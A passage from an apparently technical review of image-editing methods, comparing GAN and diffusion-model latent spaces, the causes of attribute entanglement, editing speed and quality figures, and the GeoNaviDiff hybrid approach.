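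Skewed examples and skewed training data can therefore each cause entanglement on their own. Ekin and Gandelsman changed only how they built the direction, while Gaudi and colleagues changed only the training images and fitted no direction. The evidence for a geometric cause is mostly negative, since Sambandham and Schön's vectors overlapped with little side effect and Haas and colleagues' age direction still added glasses after projection. The causes are hard to separate in that last case because the faces used to fit the direction came from the generator and carried its correlations.

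### Choosing between GANs and diffusion models

GANs edit images much faster than diffusion models. In Huang, Luo and colleagues' tests, GAN editors took between 0.015 and 0.284 seconds per image, and purely diffusion-based editors took between 3.3 and 5.8. Editing 2,000 faces for re-scoring would take about two minutes with StyleRes and nearly two hours with DiffAE. DiffAE's edits were more realistic than those of the two GAN editors that use directions, with an average Fréchet inception distance of 34.1 against 40.8 and 48.7. But VecGAN++, a GAN that learns to translate one image into another, did better than all three, at 31.1.

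The other common argument for GANs is that their latent spaces have clearer axes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *LatentGandr* that diffusion models "lack clearly defined semantic axes", which seems too strong for models trained on faces. Haas and colleagues found directions for pose, smile, gender and age by running PCA in h-space, and *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) obtained age, gender and smile directions from a model's weights, much as SeFa does for GANs. Directions can also be found from labels, as in GANs. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) does this with both class means and SVMs, and warns that an SVM may rely on shortcuts that fail in large edits. Still, Haas and colleagues' PCA directions were harder to interpret for churches and bedrooms. A GAN's Z space also has a known distribution, which makes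 its angles easier to interpret than those in h-space or a text embedding.

With a GAN, an edit of a real photograph can only be as good as the inversion. A GAN trained on portraits can also generate only portraits, whereas Ekin and Gandelsman applied their text directions to scenes and to a video generator. But text-based editors also have side effects. Two editors that follow written instructions failed to preserve glasses, hats and clothing in some of Huang, Luo and colleagues' examples, and their results varied with the starting noise.

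Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, try to get the best of both by taking the controls from a GAN and the picture from a diffusion model:

1. Find a StyleGAN2 code for a real photograph and generate two images from it, one unchanged and one with a single style channel shifted.
2. Add the same noise to the photograph and both generated images, and compute their features in h-space.
3. Scale the features to length 1, so that they lie on a sphere, and measure the rotation that leads from the unchanged image to the edited one.
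4. Carry that rotation over to the photograph's own features, and train a network to predict it from the channel shift, the features and the denoising step.

Comparing two GAN images keeps the GAN's reconstruction errors out of the edit. The rotation replaces the usual straight-line move, which would change the length of the features. For example, adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the features lengthens them by 12%. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such changes in length produce visible flaws.

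On FFHQ, GeoNaviDiff's Fréchet inception distance was 26.8, against 52.6 for the next best method and 75.7 for a standard GAN inversion. It also had the best score for how selectively each dimension encodes one factor, 0.76 against 0.61. Neither metric measures whether ageing a face adds glasses, and the main visual comparison with other methods covers smiles. The network learns to copy whatever differs between the two GAN images, so if a StyleGAN2 channel changes age and glasses together, the diffusion model will learn to do the same.
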